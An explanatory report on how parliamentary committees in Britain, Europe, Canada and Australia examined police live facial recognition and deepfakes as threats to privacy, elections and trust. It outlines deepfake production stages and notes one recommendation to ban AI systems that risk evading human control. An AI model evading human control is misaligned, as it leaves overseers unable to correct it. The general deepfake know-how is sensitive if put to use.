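# Parliamentary committee warnings about live facial recognition and deepfakes as threats to democracy

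## How face-scanning and deepfakes work, and what a parliamentary committee can do

Police use live facial recognition to compare the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of faces they are looking for. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Since 2019, committees of legislators in Britain, Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere have warned about both. The two technologies have little in common, but the warnings overlap. Committees fear for people's privacy, fair elections and public trust in institutions such as the police and the courts. Police forces and governments reply that face-scanning finds dangerous people quickly, and some researchers find that deepfakes have only small effects on the people who see them.

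### From the camera to the officer

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first used live facial recognition in 2016 and began using it regularly in January 2020. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a challenge to the force's policy, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) described how the technology works, and neither side disputed their description.

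Before a deployment, officers draw up a watchlist, the set of face images the system will search for. According to British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers a pilot on the railways, a watchlist typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries, nearly all of them custody photographs. Officers compile it no more than 24 hours beforehand. A superintendent must normally authorise the deployment, and signs must tell the public about it. Software then turns each photograph into a biometric template, a set of numbers describing the face's features, and the system searches using these templates rather than the photographs.

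Live facial recognition begins when a passer-by steps into the zone of recognition, the area where the camera can capture a usable image of a face. Current systems typically need 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of a person's eyes, so an ordinary two-megapixel camera can handle at most three or four people side by side. Glare, dim light, rain or somebody walking in front can spoil the image. If the image is good enough, the software detects the face in the video frame and computes a template from it.

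It then compares the new template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. The system raises an alert when the highest score exceeds the match threshold, which the police set in advance. A longer watchlist therefore makes an innocent passer-by more likely to resemble somebody on it. As the Home Office explains in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a lower threshold produces more alerts, including more wrong ones, while a higher threshold misses more wanted people. Laboratory tests can measure both kinds of error, but the police choose how to balance them.

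Most faces raise no alert, and the software blurs these on the operators' screens and deletes their templates at once. In the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, a reporter whose own face set off an alert writes that faces in the crowd appeared briefly on the monitors inside the police van before the software pixelated them.

When there is an alert, officers see the two images together. A specially trained officer decides whether the match is plausible and whether to approach the person. British Transport Police instruct their officers that an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, search or detention, and that people may take another route around the zone to avoid having their faces captured. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an ordinary alert at a deployment in Victoria, central London.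 Within the first hour, officers stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Watchlists include people under such restrictions as well as fugitives, so a correct alert may lead only to brief questioning.

Afterwards, the Metropolitan Police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and the camera footage within 31 days, with some exceptions. British Transport Police delete the biometric data behind an alert within 24 hours, unless they need it for an investigation or a complaint.

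A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it performs verification, which means checking one face against one stored image to confirm the person's identity. Police systems perform identification, which means checking one face against many to find out whose it is. Police can do this live or after the event. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator searches a database using a stored image of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a bystander's phone. The software returns a list of the most similar custody photographs, a trained operator looks for a true match, and an investigating officer makes further checks. According to the Home Office, every force in England and Wales searches this way, thousands of times a month, while at least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by December 2025. Some officers can also photograph a person in front of them and look the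 face up with an app.

The difference affects who might suffer from a mistake. A retrospective search can wrongly pick out someone whose custody photograph the police already hold, while a live system can wrongly pick out anyone who walks down the street.

### How people make deepfakes

Most deepfakes are made with a generative model, software that has learned patterns from many images or sounds and can produce new examples. In one common method, called diffusion, the model learns to reverse the gradual destruction of an image by noise, so that it can turn noise into a plausible picture. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) divides the production of a deepfake into five stages. First, the maker collects pictures or recordings of the target. Software then finds and aligns the face. Next, the maker trains a model on the target or adapts a general one. The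 model then generates new frames or sound. Finally, a clean-up blends edges, matches colours and re-encodes the file, which hides many of the traces. A model built for one person needs pictures of that person in many poses, expressions and kinds of light. General models have already been trained on a great many faces, so they need much less material.

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head in existing footage, and keeps the pose, lighting and background. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) tested how viewers react to a deepfake of this sort. It animated a portrait with a published model that other researchers had already trained, pasted the moving portrait over the presenter's face in a recorded lesson, and trained a voice model to repeat the narration in a new voice. This required a portrait, a source video and enough skill to run research software. Ready-made tools require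 less skill, but their results are uneven. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools. Many were still imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person in real time well enough to threaten online identity checks.

Cloning a voice takes less material. The maker either types text for the model to speak or records their own speech for the model to convert into the target's voice. According to a forecast in Fortune (2025), a few seconds of the target's speech are enough for a convincing clone, complete with pauses and breathing. Politicians typically have hours of recorded speech online.

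Fully generated video needs no original footage. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 silent clips of people giving speeches, talking to a webcam or sitting for interviews, in order to test detection software. They made some clips from only a written description of the scene and others from a single still frame, which the generator animated. A description of a man at a lectern doesn't determine whose face appears, so anyone who wants to fake a speech by a particular politician will usually want a still frame of that politician, or a generator that can already reproduce the face.

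Shykula and colleagues also found that a five-second clip took about 3, 12 or 33 minutes to make on a single high-end data-centre processor, depending on which of three freely downloadable models they used. They also used four commercial generators through one paid platform, which required no special hardware. They left out podium and press-room scenes there because of the platform's restrictions, but the providers refused only six of about 800 other requests. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately does not face such restrictions.

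According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. This applies to making a harmful fake, which need not be flawless. A long video of a well-known person, with matching voice, gestures and background, still takes more patience to make than a ten-second voice message.

### What a committee can do about it

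A legislative committee is a group of members of a parliament that takes evidence and publishes reports but cannot itself make law. Procedures differ between countries. In Britain, the committees that investigate policy are called select committees and sit in the House of Commons, the House of Lords, or jointly. Their members come from several parties and must be backbenchers, which excludes ministers.

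An inquiry usually begins with terms of reference and a public call for written evidence, as the Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains. Academics, think tanks, companies, lobby groups and individuals respond, and the committee invites some of them to a hearing. It may also hire a specialist adviser. The chair then tries to get every member to agree on one report, because a unanimous report is more likely to win cross-party support. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings for its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The campaign group Privacy International made one of those submissions and was then invited to give oral evidence, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

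This process is weak because members depend heavily on what witnesses bring them, and the people who write in tend to have a stake in the answer. Hearings are the main check, since members can press witnesses on points they skim over in writing. In one UK Parliament transcript, a senior police officer tells a Lords committee that an officer of at least the rank of assistant chief constable decides whether to deploy the cameras. The chair immediately asks whether a live person also decides about the matches.

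Committees can formally send for people, papers and records. This power does not cover ministers or other members of either House, and the Institute for Government notes it is generally accepted that committees could not enforce a summons against anyone else. They therefore rely on witnesses' goodwill and on the embarrassment that refusing would cause. Embarrassment can be considerable, as when Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in 2018 after inadvertently misleading a Commons committee about the Windrush scandal.

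The government has undertaken to answer each committee report within two months "when possible", according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but replies often come late. The government may also reject every recommendation, because committees have no power to enforce them, as the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Select Committee?* explains. In a Lords debate in November 2022, a peer complained that ministers had denied the need for new legislation each time the peer raised the lack of a legal basis for face-scanning (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Sometimes the government does not reply at all. Privacy International reports that the deadline for answering the Joint Committee on Human Rights passed in November 2026 without any commitments. A general election dissolves the Commons committees and stops their unfinished inquiries, which the next parliament's committees need not take up.

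### How the harm is supposed to happen

Live facial recognition raises privacy concerns because it takes biometric data from people who have not consented and may not know. The claimants in the London case stressed that the police do not suspect the overwhelming majority of these people of anything, and that a false match can lead to intrusive questioning, though they did not argue that the technique is always unlawful. Deepfakes invade privacy by using a person's face or voice without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tools that turn ordinary photographs of someone into sexually explicit images, which abusers use to humiliate or blackmail victims, most of whom are women and girls.

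The fear with elections is that voters will see or hear a deepfake of a candidate saying something the candidate never said, believe it, and vote differently or stay at home. Fabricated compromising material can also push a candidate out of public life.

Face-scanning could affect elections indirectly, through what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful acts, such as protest, because they expect to be watched. British Transport Police guidance requires officers who authorise a deployment to consider whether it might discourage people from joining a lawful protest. They must also treat polling stations, and places where people go to meet their elected representatives, as inherently sensitive, because being there may reveal something about a person. These precautions are not evidence that anyone has stayed away.

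Critics cited by The Star say that live facial recognition treats every passer-by as a potential suspect and so undermines the presumption of innocence. Others fear that the police will use it unfairly against ethnic minorities. If either belief spread, it could reduce public confidence in the police even where the system made few mistakes. Deepfakes threaten trust by making recordings in general less believable. Gazis and colleagues describe how authentic recordings become easier to dismiss, and how public figures can exploit the doubt. When someone escapes blame by calling genuine evidence fake, the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend. Liars can benefit this way even if no deepfake exists, as long as their audience knows that one could. Loud warnings about deepfakes, including a committee's, might therefore make such false denials more believable.

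Committees also differ over who is doing the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights used a rights framing, in which the state or a company harms people, when it wrote about face-scanning without consent and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. The research institute RAND Europe used a security framing, in which a hostile actor harms the state, in a study for Britain's defence and foreign ministries that Biometric Update summarises in *RAND warns of hostile use of AI deepfakes, risks to privacy, democracy*. RAND Europe described deepfakes as a means of political warfare and electoral interference, and warned that democracies may be more exposed to them than their rivals. It described facial recognition as an instrument of repression in authoritarian states.

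How the threat is framed affects the remedy. Somebody worried about rights will want limits on what the police and companies may do, while somebody worried about hostile states may want to give the authorities more power to detect and respond. The framing also affects what would count as proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that fake content can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake. A sexual deepfake of a candidate wrongs her even if it deceives nobody. But a forged speech in her voice can change an election only if enough voters believe it, or if the possibility of forgery lets a rival disown a genuine recording.

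## Committee inquiries into face-scanning in public places

In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called on the government to halt police use of live facial recognition. It wanted no further trials until Parliament had passed a law on the technology and the government had set rules for running trials and a system for judging their results. In a debate reproduced by Streetguide, committee member Darren Jones said its witnesses had included Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, and Baroness Williams, a Home Office minister. The police still described their deployments as trials. The government did not order a halt, and in January 2020 the Metropolitan Police moved to regular use.

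Scottish legislators examined live facial recognition before Police Scotland had started using it. In 2020 the Justice Sub-Committee on Policing held a short inquiry and concluded that the technology would be a "radical departure" from policing by consent, the principle that the police depend on public approval and cooperation. It told Police Scotland to demonstrate that legislation provided for the technology and that its use would meet human rights and data protection requirements. This put the burden of proof on the police, whereas critics in England had to object to deployments already under way. But the sub-committee had not established what the public thought. It said politicians could help determine whether there was public consent, and asked for a much wider debate that also covered private companies and the rest of the public sector.

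In January 2021 the European Parliament adopted a report that dealt with mass surveillance and deepfakes together, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions. The report covered states' use of AI in war and in civil life, and members treated both technologies as dangers to individual rights and to the state itself. According to the text in Biometric Update's *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*, they invited the European Commission, the EU's executive, to assess the effects of a moratorium on facial recognition and, depending on the findings, to consider one. It would have covered public authorities' use in public spaces, schools and healthcare premises, and police use in places such as airports. It would have lasted until the results were free of bias, which better software could achieve, and until there were strict safeguards against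 misuse, which only legislators or regulators could provide.

### Peers ask whether it is legal

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee spent two years pressing ministers on the law. Its March 2022 report, *Technology rules?*, examined AI tools across the justice system in England and Wales. The committee's witnesses included the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, and the Home Office's director for data and identity, whose session appears in its *New technologies and the application of the law* (2022).

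The peers accepted that facial recognition can prevent crime, save police time and produce new leads. According to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*, they feared that without proper controls such tools could undermine human rights, fair trials and the rule of law. They also worried that officers would assume the computer must be right. They proposed a national body to regulate the tools and insisted that people should always make the final decisions. According to Biometric Update's *Hand wringing about AI spreads to government and big business*, they also wanted a compulsory register of every algorithm in use and a "duty of candour" obliging the police to be open about all their AI tools. None of these measures would have required the police to stop using their cameras.

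The government was not persuaded. Parallel Parliament's *Technology rules* (2022) records that one peer in the Lords debate on the report called the government's response "wholly inadequate". The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, asked the Home Office to slow the rollout because small but persistent error rates would harm people. Baroness Williams, who had given evidence to the Commons committee in 2019, refused to slow it, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office hears caution but wants action on facial recognition surveillance*.

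In January 2024 the Lords committee wrote to the Home Secretary about live facial recognition alone. The Independent's *Police widening use of live facial scanning with no clear legal grounds* quotes the letter. The peers again acknowledged that the technology might help catch criminals, but they were "deeply concerned" that forces were expanding its use without proper scrutiny. They found no rigorous standards, no system of regulation and no consistency in how forces trained officers. The chair, Baroness Hamwee, asked, "Is it actually legal?" Edgar reports in *Facial Recognition Regulation Needed, House of Lords Says* that the committee wanted immediate legislation.

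The government's reply claimed six times, by Computer Weekly's count, that a "comprehensive legal framework" already existed. Ministers cited the 2020 *Bridges* case, in which the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of the technology unlawful on several grounds. They described it as a test case that had clarified the law. They also said that national guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for officers in England and Wales, now set out who could go on a watchlist and when forces could use the cameras. Independent testing of the algorithms, they argued, meant that forces were meeting their legal duty to consider equality.

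The College's guidance resolves the complaint that officers had no rules about watchlists. It does less to resolve the complaint about training, which concerned what forces did in practice. Parliament also did not vote on the guidance. Much of the disagreement was therefore about who should write the rules, which more evidence about the cameras' accuracy could not have settled.

Some politicians still wanted live facial recognition stopped, and Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for “immediate stop” to live facial recognition surveillance* publicised one such appeal, made outside the committees. In support, the campaign group calculated that over 89% of UK police alerts to date had wrongly identified members of the public. That figure combines the poor early years with later ones, so it is a weak measure of how the newer systems perform.

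Legislators abroad also disagreed about the remedy. In October 2022 the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons called for a moratorium on facial recognition by the police and by industry, except where the Privacy Commissioner had been consulted or a court had authorised the use. Canadian concern had grown out of the national police force's use of Clearview AI, a company that collected photographs of people from the internet and let the police search them. Because this is retrospective facial recognition, a rule about cameras in the street would not have covered it. In February 2024 the Irish parliament's Justice Committee had before it a government draft bill to let the police search recorded footage with facial recognition. Its members could examine the wording of the power before the police received it, which their British counterparts had been unable to do.

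In 2019 British MPs had also asked for a law, but they wanted the police to stop using live facial recognition until it was passed. By 2024 the peers were asking for a law while the police carried on using the technology. Each year of regular use made a halt harder to request, since the police could point to arrests they would have to give up.

### What campaigners told the human rights committee

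The Joint Committee on Human Rights launched a broad inquiry in July 2025 into whether British law protects people's rights from AI. Face-scanning soon became a prominent example. In written evidence, academics from PROBabLE Futures (2025) noted that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, an official watchdog, believed the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. The academics asked for a legal framework and independent oversight.

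On 29 October 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from four campaign groups. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, estimated from police figures that officers had scanned about 3 million faces so far that year, and that fewer than one scan in a thousand had led to a positive identification and an arrest. Most people in a busy street are not on a watchlist, and even a perfect system would not flag them, so this figure does not measure error.

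Carlo's evidence on errors came from her many years of monitoring deployments. She had watched the system flag women as wanted men. In one year at the Notting Hill Carnival, she recalled, it had produced 100 or 101 alerts, of which 99 were wrong. She then began to describe how the police had stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match at London Bridge. Thompson was her fellow claimant in a High Court case that was about to be heard. The chair, Lord Alton, interrupted her because committees cannot discuss live court cases, so the members heard only an outline.

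Some committee members challenged the witnesses. Afzal Khan, an MP, asked whether better technology might eliminate the errors. Lord Sewell complained that none of the witnesses had said anything positive about AI. He argued that the police already profile people when investigating knife crime, and that an accurate camera might be fairer than an officer's instinct. He asked why they should not argue for more AI.

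Carlo agreed that the Metropolitan Police's algorithm had "got a lot better" and was making far fewer misidentifications, but she did not think accuracy was the central issue. She asked the members to imagine an officer at Westminster station who took a fingerprint from every passenger and promised to throw it away afterwards. She thought the cameras' speed made such a check more intrusive because it let the police carry it out on an enormous scale. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International went further, telling the committee that mass facial recognition is fundamentally incompatible with human rights, whatever its error rate.

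These answers shifted the argument to objections that better software cannot resolve. They also left Lord Sewell's comparison largely unanswered. If the alternative to a camera is an officer who stops people on instinct, it matters which leads to more mistaken stops, and none of the witnesses offered figures on that.

Other claims depended on the witnesses' word. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International warned that the technology could discourage people from protesting and even affect which routes they take. She explained why this might happen, but cited no study or case of anyone who had stayed away. tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who directs Glitch, a charity that campaigns against the abuse of Black women online, told the committee that police in Manchester had recently used the technology without telling people beforehand. She also said that officers had questioned people who wanted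 to opt out, and suggested that opting out was not possible. British Transport Police's written policy lets people walk another way, but that is a different force, so both accounts could be true. No police officer was present for the committee to ask.

The committee seems to have heard no police witnesses at any of its ten hearings. Its witness list includes academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI, but no police. When it wrote about face-scanning, it had heard the critics in person and knew the Home Office's case mainly from letters.

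At the same hearing, lasade-anderson described how people use sexualised deepfakes to threaten or coerce their partners. She cited research by the advocacy campaign #MyImageMyChoice, which found that 98% of all deepfakes online in 2023 were sexually explicit and that 99% depicted women, but she did not explain how the campaign had counted them. Her legal argument had firmer support from *Volodina v Russia* (2021), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted that online abuse involving intimate images violates the right to private life. She argued that such abuse also breaches the ban on degrading treatment.

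Lasade-Anderson's main complaint was that victims have no practical remedy. The Online Safety Act makes it a crime to share such images, but a conviction does not compensate victims. She told the members that the Women and Equalities Committee had recently asked the government to open the criminal injuries compensation scheme to victims of online sexual offences, and to create a quick and cheap civil procedure like the one in British Columbia. The government had rejected both requests. It said the Online Safety Act already did what the proposed civil procedure would do, but she considered the existing routes costly and hard to use.

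### The Home Office changes its mind about the law

Ministers had begun to shift their position before the committee finished its inquiry. In a Lords debate in July 2025, a peer asked for an independent regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied that a "plethora" of organisations was already looking at different aspects of regulation, and that the Home Secretary was considering clearer guidance. He defended facial recognition as an effective tool and said it was a good thing if it helped to stop crime and identify suspects.

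On 4 December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new law. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, announced it in a written statement. *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (Jones, 2025) presented a clearer legal framework as a way to support the police's adoption of a "powerful and effective tool". Jones hoped that a statute would give the police the confidence to use the technology more, whereas the committees had asked for one to restrain them.

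The government defends the technology largely by citing arrests. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police between September 2024 and September 2025, for offences that included rape, domestic abuse, knife crime and robbery. More than a quarter involved violence against women and girls. Retrospective searches led to another 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. Human rights law also protects the victims of these crimes, and the committee later acknowledged that facial recognition might help uphold their rights.

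Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, argued for police use of facial recognition in the Lords on 9 December. He said the technology "is far better at spotting people than people are", according to Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology*. He conceded that it must not discriminate by race, and he was surprised by new test results suggesting that it did. But he thought it too effective to abandon, and wanted the government to examine the problem to make the technology work. Lord Hanson agreed, and added that a retrospective match is not usually the only evidence against a suspect. Hogan-Howe also told peers that the Court of Appeal had found facial recognition lawful, as Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) records. That is a generous reading of *Bridges*, because South Wales Police lost the case, although the judges did not forbid the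 technology itself.

Lord Hanson maintained in the same debate that the police had an established legal basis, but announced that ministers would still introduce a "bespoke" framework (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

On 18 December, the Joint Committee on Human Rights sent the Home Secretary questions about police use of facial recognition on children and about bias in the software. According to Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children bias report*, the College of Policing's guidance treats putting a child on a watchlist as particularly sensitive but does not limit the practice, and the committee asked whether ministers would. Government-commissioned tests had found more false matches for Asian and Black people, and for Black women in particular. The committee asked whether these differences were compatible with human rights law and whether they would change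 how the police used the software, according to CADE's *UK human rights committee questions police use of facial recognition on children*.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had received a copy. In a reply that UK Parliament published, he supported the committee's concerns and promised to tell the Home Office that any new oversight must be "meaningful" and command the confidence of Parliament and the public.

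In her reply in February 2026, Jones acknowledged that the points about bias were important, but emphasised that algorithms do not make decisions and that officers check the results by hand. The Home Office had bought a new algorithm for forces to pilot, and tests had shown that it "can be used" at settings with no statistically significant bias. She also described the existing law on facial recognition as "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Two years earlier, ministers in the previous government had assured the Lords committee that the law was comprehensive. A law can be both comprehensive and hard to follow, but the policing minister had now conceded much of what the peers had complained about.

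In the committee's next letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), dated 19 March, Lord Alton used the concession to ask whether the government was confident that such a complicated framework could keep its expansion plans compatible with human rights. Those plans included 40 new vans equipped with live facial recognition for town centres in England and Wales. He also asked whether wider use should wait for the new law. This was the closest the committee's letters came to the 2019 demand, and it concerned only the expansion.

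Other questions in the letter were more precise than any asked at the hearing. Lord Alton noted that an algorithm that can be used without significant bias can presumably also be used with it, and asked whether the police had to use the settings that avoid it. He asked how many people the police had arrested because of a mistaken facial recognition match, and whether anyone recorded the number. He also asked what rules would apply to shops and other private users if the new law covered only the police.

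The committee set a deadline of 13 April. Jones's reply, which Parliament lists as *Correspondence from the Minister of State for Policing Crime* (2026), is dated 11 May.

Jones had meanwhile explained in a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (2026), that any algorithm forces buy with Home Office money must undergo independent tests for bias, which help determine the settings at which it can safely run. She also disclosed that the Home Office had not formally assessed whether the cameras reduce local crime or work better than traditional policing, though it would publish an impact assessment alongside the legislation. The department could not yet tell how many of those arrests officers would have made without the cameras. In June, she confirmed in another written answer, *Biometrics* (2026), that the government had issued no specific guidance on the ethical use of surveillance technologies,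 but said that every deployment must serve a policing purpose and comply with data protection, equality and human rights law.

### The report of September 2026

Ten members agreed the text of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 9 September 2026, and the committee published it five days later. The report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). The committee's central demand is an AI bill. The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not produced a dedicated bill.

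The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in its summary that AI scans people's faces in public places "without their consent", a phrase campaigners had already used. The phrase is accurate, but lack of consent does not by itself make the scanning unlawful, because the police do many lawful things without consent. The scanning's legality depends on whether the interference has a proper legal basis and is proportionate, meaning no greater than its aim justifies.

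The committee's broader criticisms apply to both face-scanning and sexualised deepfakes. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, so they cannot complain. The law also tends to apply only when somebody uses a system, so the companies that build AI can pass liability on to their customers.

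The committee proposed to sort AI systems by risk and ban the worst uses, which Rijo quotes as "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". The list does not name live facial recognition, so whether the ban would cover police scanning faces from a van on a high street depends on the meaning of "inappropriate". The committee left the details to a public consultation, which postpones a decision on the clear ban on mass face-scanning that Amnesty and Glitch had asked for.

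The same recommendation would also prohibit the development of very powerful AI systems that risk causing widespread harm, including by evading human control. A minister ready to restrict the use of biometric data would have to agree to this ban as well to accept the recommendation in full.

A system that posed a high risk to human rights but was not banned would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy it. If the law classed live facial recognition as high-risk, a police force would need approval from outside the police before using it. At British Transport Police, a superintendent's approval is normally enough. Companies and public bodies would also have to carry out due diligence throughout design, development and deployment, with duties that depended on their role and the severity of the risk. The committee suggested the European Union's AI Act as a starting point.

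For sexualised deepfakes, the due diligence duty probably matters more than the bans. The law currently targets mainly people who share the images. A duty on developers would require companies to consider, before releasing an image generator, how people might use it to make fake nudes of a classmate or colleague. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block them. New duties would do less about open models people have already downloaded and can run at home. Nor would they by themselves give victims the cheap route to compensation that Lasade-Anderson asked for.

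The committee also said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. It was discussing automated decisions in general, but the point is relevant to the Home Office's main defence of facial recognition, that an officer always checks the match. By the committee's standard, ministers would have to show that officers do reject bad matches.

The committee's call for a single regulator departs further from the evidence than any of its other recommendations. It wants one independent statutory body to take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI and none devoted to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. But the regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 stressed money and closer cooperation, and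 warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. Amnesty's Ruiz doubted whether any one body could cope with everything from facial recognition to welfare benefits, and cited the state of English rivers as an example of what a regulator can fail to prevent. The committee could reasonably have decided that gaps between 13 bodies are worse than one overstretched body, but its witnesses had not agreed on that.

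The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. The closest it came to an early answer was a letter that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, sent to a different committee nine days after the report appeared. Narayan (2026) described the safety and security of the British people as the overriding priority and promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He did not commit to a bill or mention the human rights report. When the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) went online on 1 December, its signatories complained that the government had still not responded.

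The government did act on police cameras, but through a different department. In November the Home Office published its response to the consultation and its plan for a legal framework, which will form part of a Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Ministers agreed to legislate seven years after MPs asked the police to stop using the technology until Parliament had passed a law, and the police are still using it. The government has still not replied to the committee's proposals on AI developers, sexualised deepfakes and a single regulator.

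## Committee inquiries into deepfakes and elections

Committees that examined deepfakes and elections worried about forgers, foreign governments and dishonest campaigners, and often wanted public authorities to do more, whereas the inquiries into live facial recognition were mostly about limits on the police. The deepfake committees also had fewer figures to work with. They relied mainly on incidents in other countries and witnesses' judgements about what might happen next, while British committees studying facial recognition could ask the police how many faces they had scanned and how many people they had arrested.

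### The Australian Senate prepares for an election

In March 2024 the Australian Senate set up a select committee on the adoption of AI. The committee held six public hearings before its interim report of October 2024. A federal election was likely in May 2025, and the report was devoted entirely to democracy.

The Australian Parliament's *Impacts of AI on Democracy* presents the findings of a Senate inquiry. The Department of Home Affairs told the senators that foreign governments could use AI to run influence campaigns quickly, cheaply and in many languages, to incite protests or deepen cultural divisions. The Australian National University's Tech Policy Design Centre feared that voters who could no longer tell what was real would lose interest in politics. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation warned of the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real recordings as fake. Andrew Ray,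 who had written a law journal article on political deepfakes, pointed out that many Australians now vote before election day. If a deepfake appeared during early voting, some people might vote before the candidate could rebut it. Ray's argument is more useful than the general warnings because it identifies when a correction would come too late.

Some witnesses were not alarmed. Australia's chief scientist, Catherine Foley, compared AI with the printing press, which spread both education and propaganda. Three researchers at RMIT University thought AI tools could help voters understand legislation and policy debates. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that deepfakes "on their own, are not particularly harmful". He blamed social media platforms for showing them to millions of people.

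The committee looked overseas for proof that the threat was real. Tom Rogers, the electoral commissioner, listed uses of AI in other countries' elections that year, including a robocall that reportedly cloned President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to skip a primary. But the list also included ordinary campaigning, such as a video in which Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, Imran Khan, claimed victory for his own party, and Indonesian candidates' use of AI for speechwriting and artwork. South Korea's election authority had found 388 items that broke a new ban on deepfake campaign videos, but that count doesn't show whether voters believed them. The committee did not estimate how many voters changed their minds or stayed at home in any of these cases.

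The senators concluded that there was a "near certainty" of similar attempts at the coming Australian election. That was a reasonable prediction, since the tools were cheap and people had already used them in many countries. But it concerned only attempts, and the committee's evidence could not support a finding that deepfakes would damage the election.

The evidence of harm to women in politics was more direct. Deakin Law School argued that harassment with deepfakes harms women in public life more than men because it attacks their competence and their right to be there. The committee also quoted Clare McGlynn, a legal expert on online abuse, who said deepfake pornography had "definitely been weaponised against women politicians".

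The committee also found a gap in Australian electoral law. The law requires campaign material to name whoever authorised it and prohibits misleading people about how to cast a vote, but it does not stop a party from publishing a fake video in which an opponent announces an unpopular policy. Rogers said his commission lacked the legal powers and technical means to deal properly even with AI-made falsehoods about the voting process. He also did not want to police other political claims, because he saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality". The committee agreed, which left it without an obvious body to enforce a ban on political deepfakes.

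It therefore recommended voluntary codes before the election. These would cover watermarking, which embeds a signal in a file to show that AI made it, and credentialling, which attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. The senators said they were unconvinced that voluntary codes would be enough in the long run. The Tech Council of Australia, which supports watermarking, had warned them that bad actors might create false watermarks. The people most likely to deceive voters are also unlikely to follow a voluntary code.

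The committee asked the government to review two stronger measures in time to legislate before the election after next: mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms, and a possible ban on political deepfakes during election periods. It also wanted the planned safeguards for high-risk AI to cover elections, and it wanted better education about AI, including for members of parliament.

### Four of the six senators object

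Dudley-Nicholson wrote in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* that four of the six senators on the committee disputed its report. Two thought it too slow, and two feared it would lead to rushed restrictions on speech.

The deputy chair, David Shoebridge of the Greens, wanted a temporary ban on deepfakes. He pointed out in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens* that existing law let anyone publish a deepfake of the prime minister as long as it carried the proper authorisation. His ban would have applied from the formal start of the election until the day after the vote, with exemptions for satire, news reporting and fair criticism. The measure would have expired when the new parliament began.

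The proposal was ambiguous. Shoebridge complained about authorised deepfakes, but his ban was aimed at "unauthorised" AI-generated videos of candidates. It would have covered the deepfakes he complained about if "unauthorised" meant made without the candidate's permission, but not if it meant lacking the official authorisation notice. Parliament could have fixed the wording, but would have had only a few months to do so.

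The independent senator David Pocock went further in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, calling for a ban on any generative AI content in election material. He argued that a country which had held 47 federal elections without the technology could hold one more. Such a ban would have been simpler to state than one on deceptive deepfakes, but it would also have prohibited harmless uses, such as an AI-drawn background on a leaflet.

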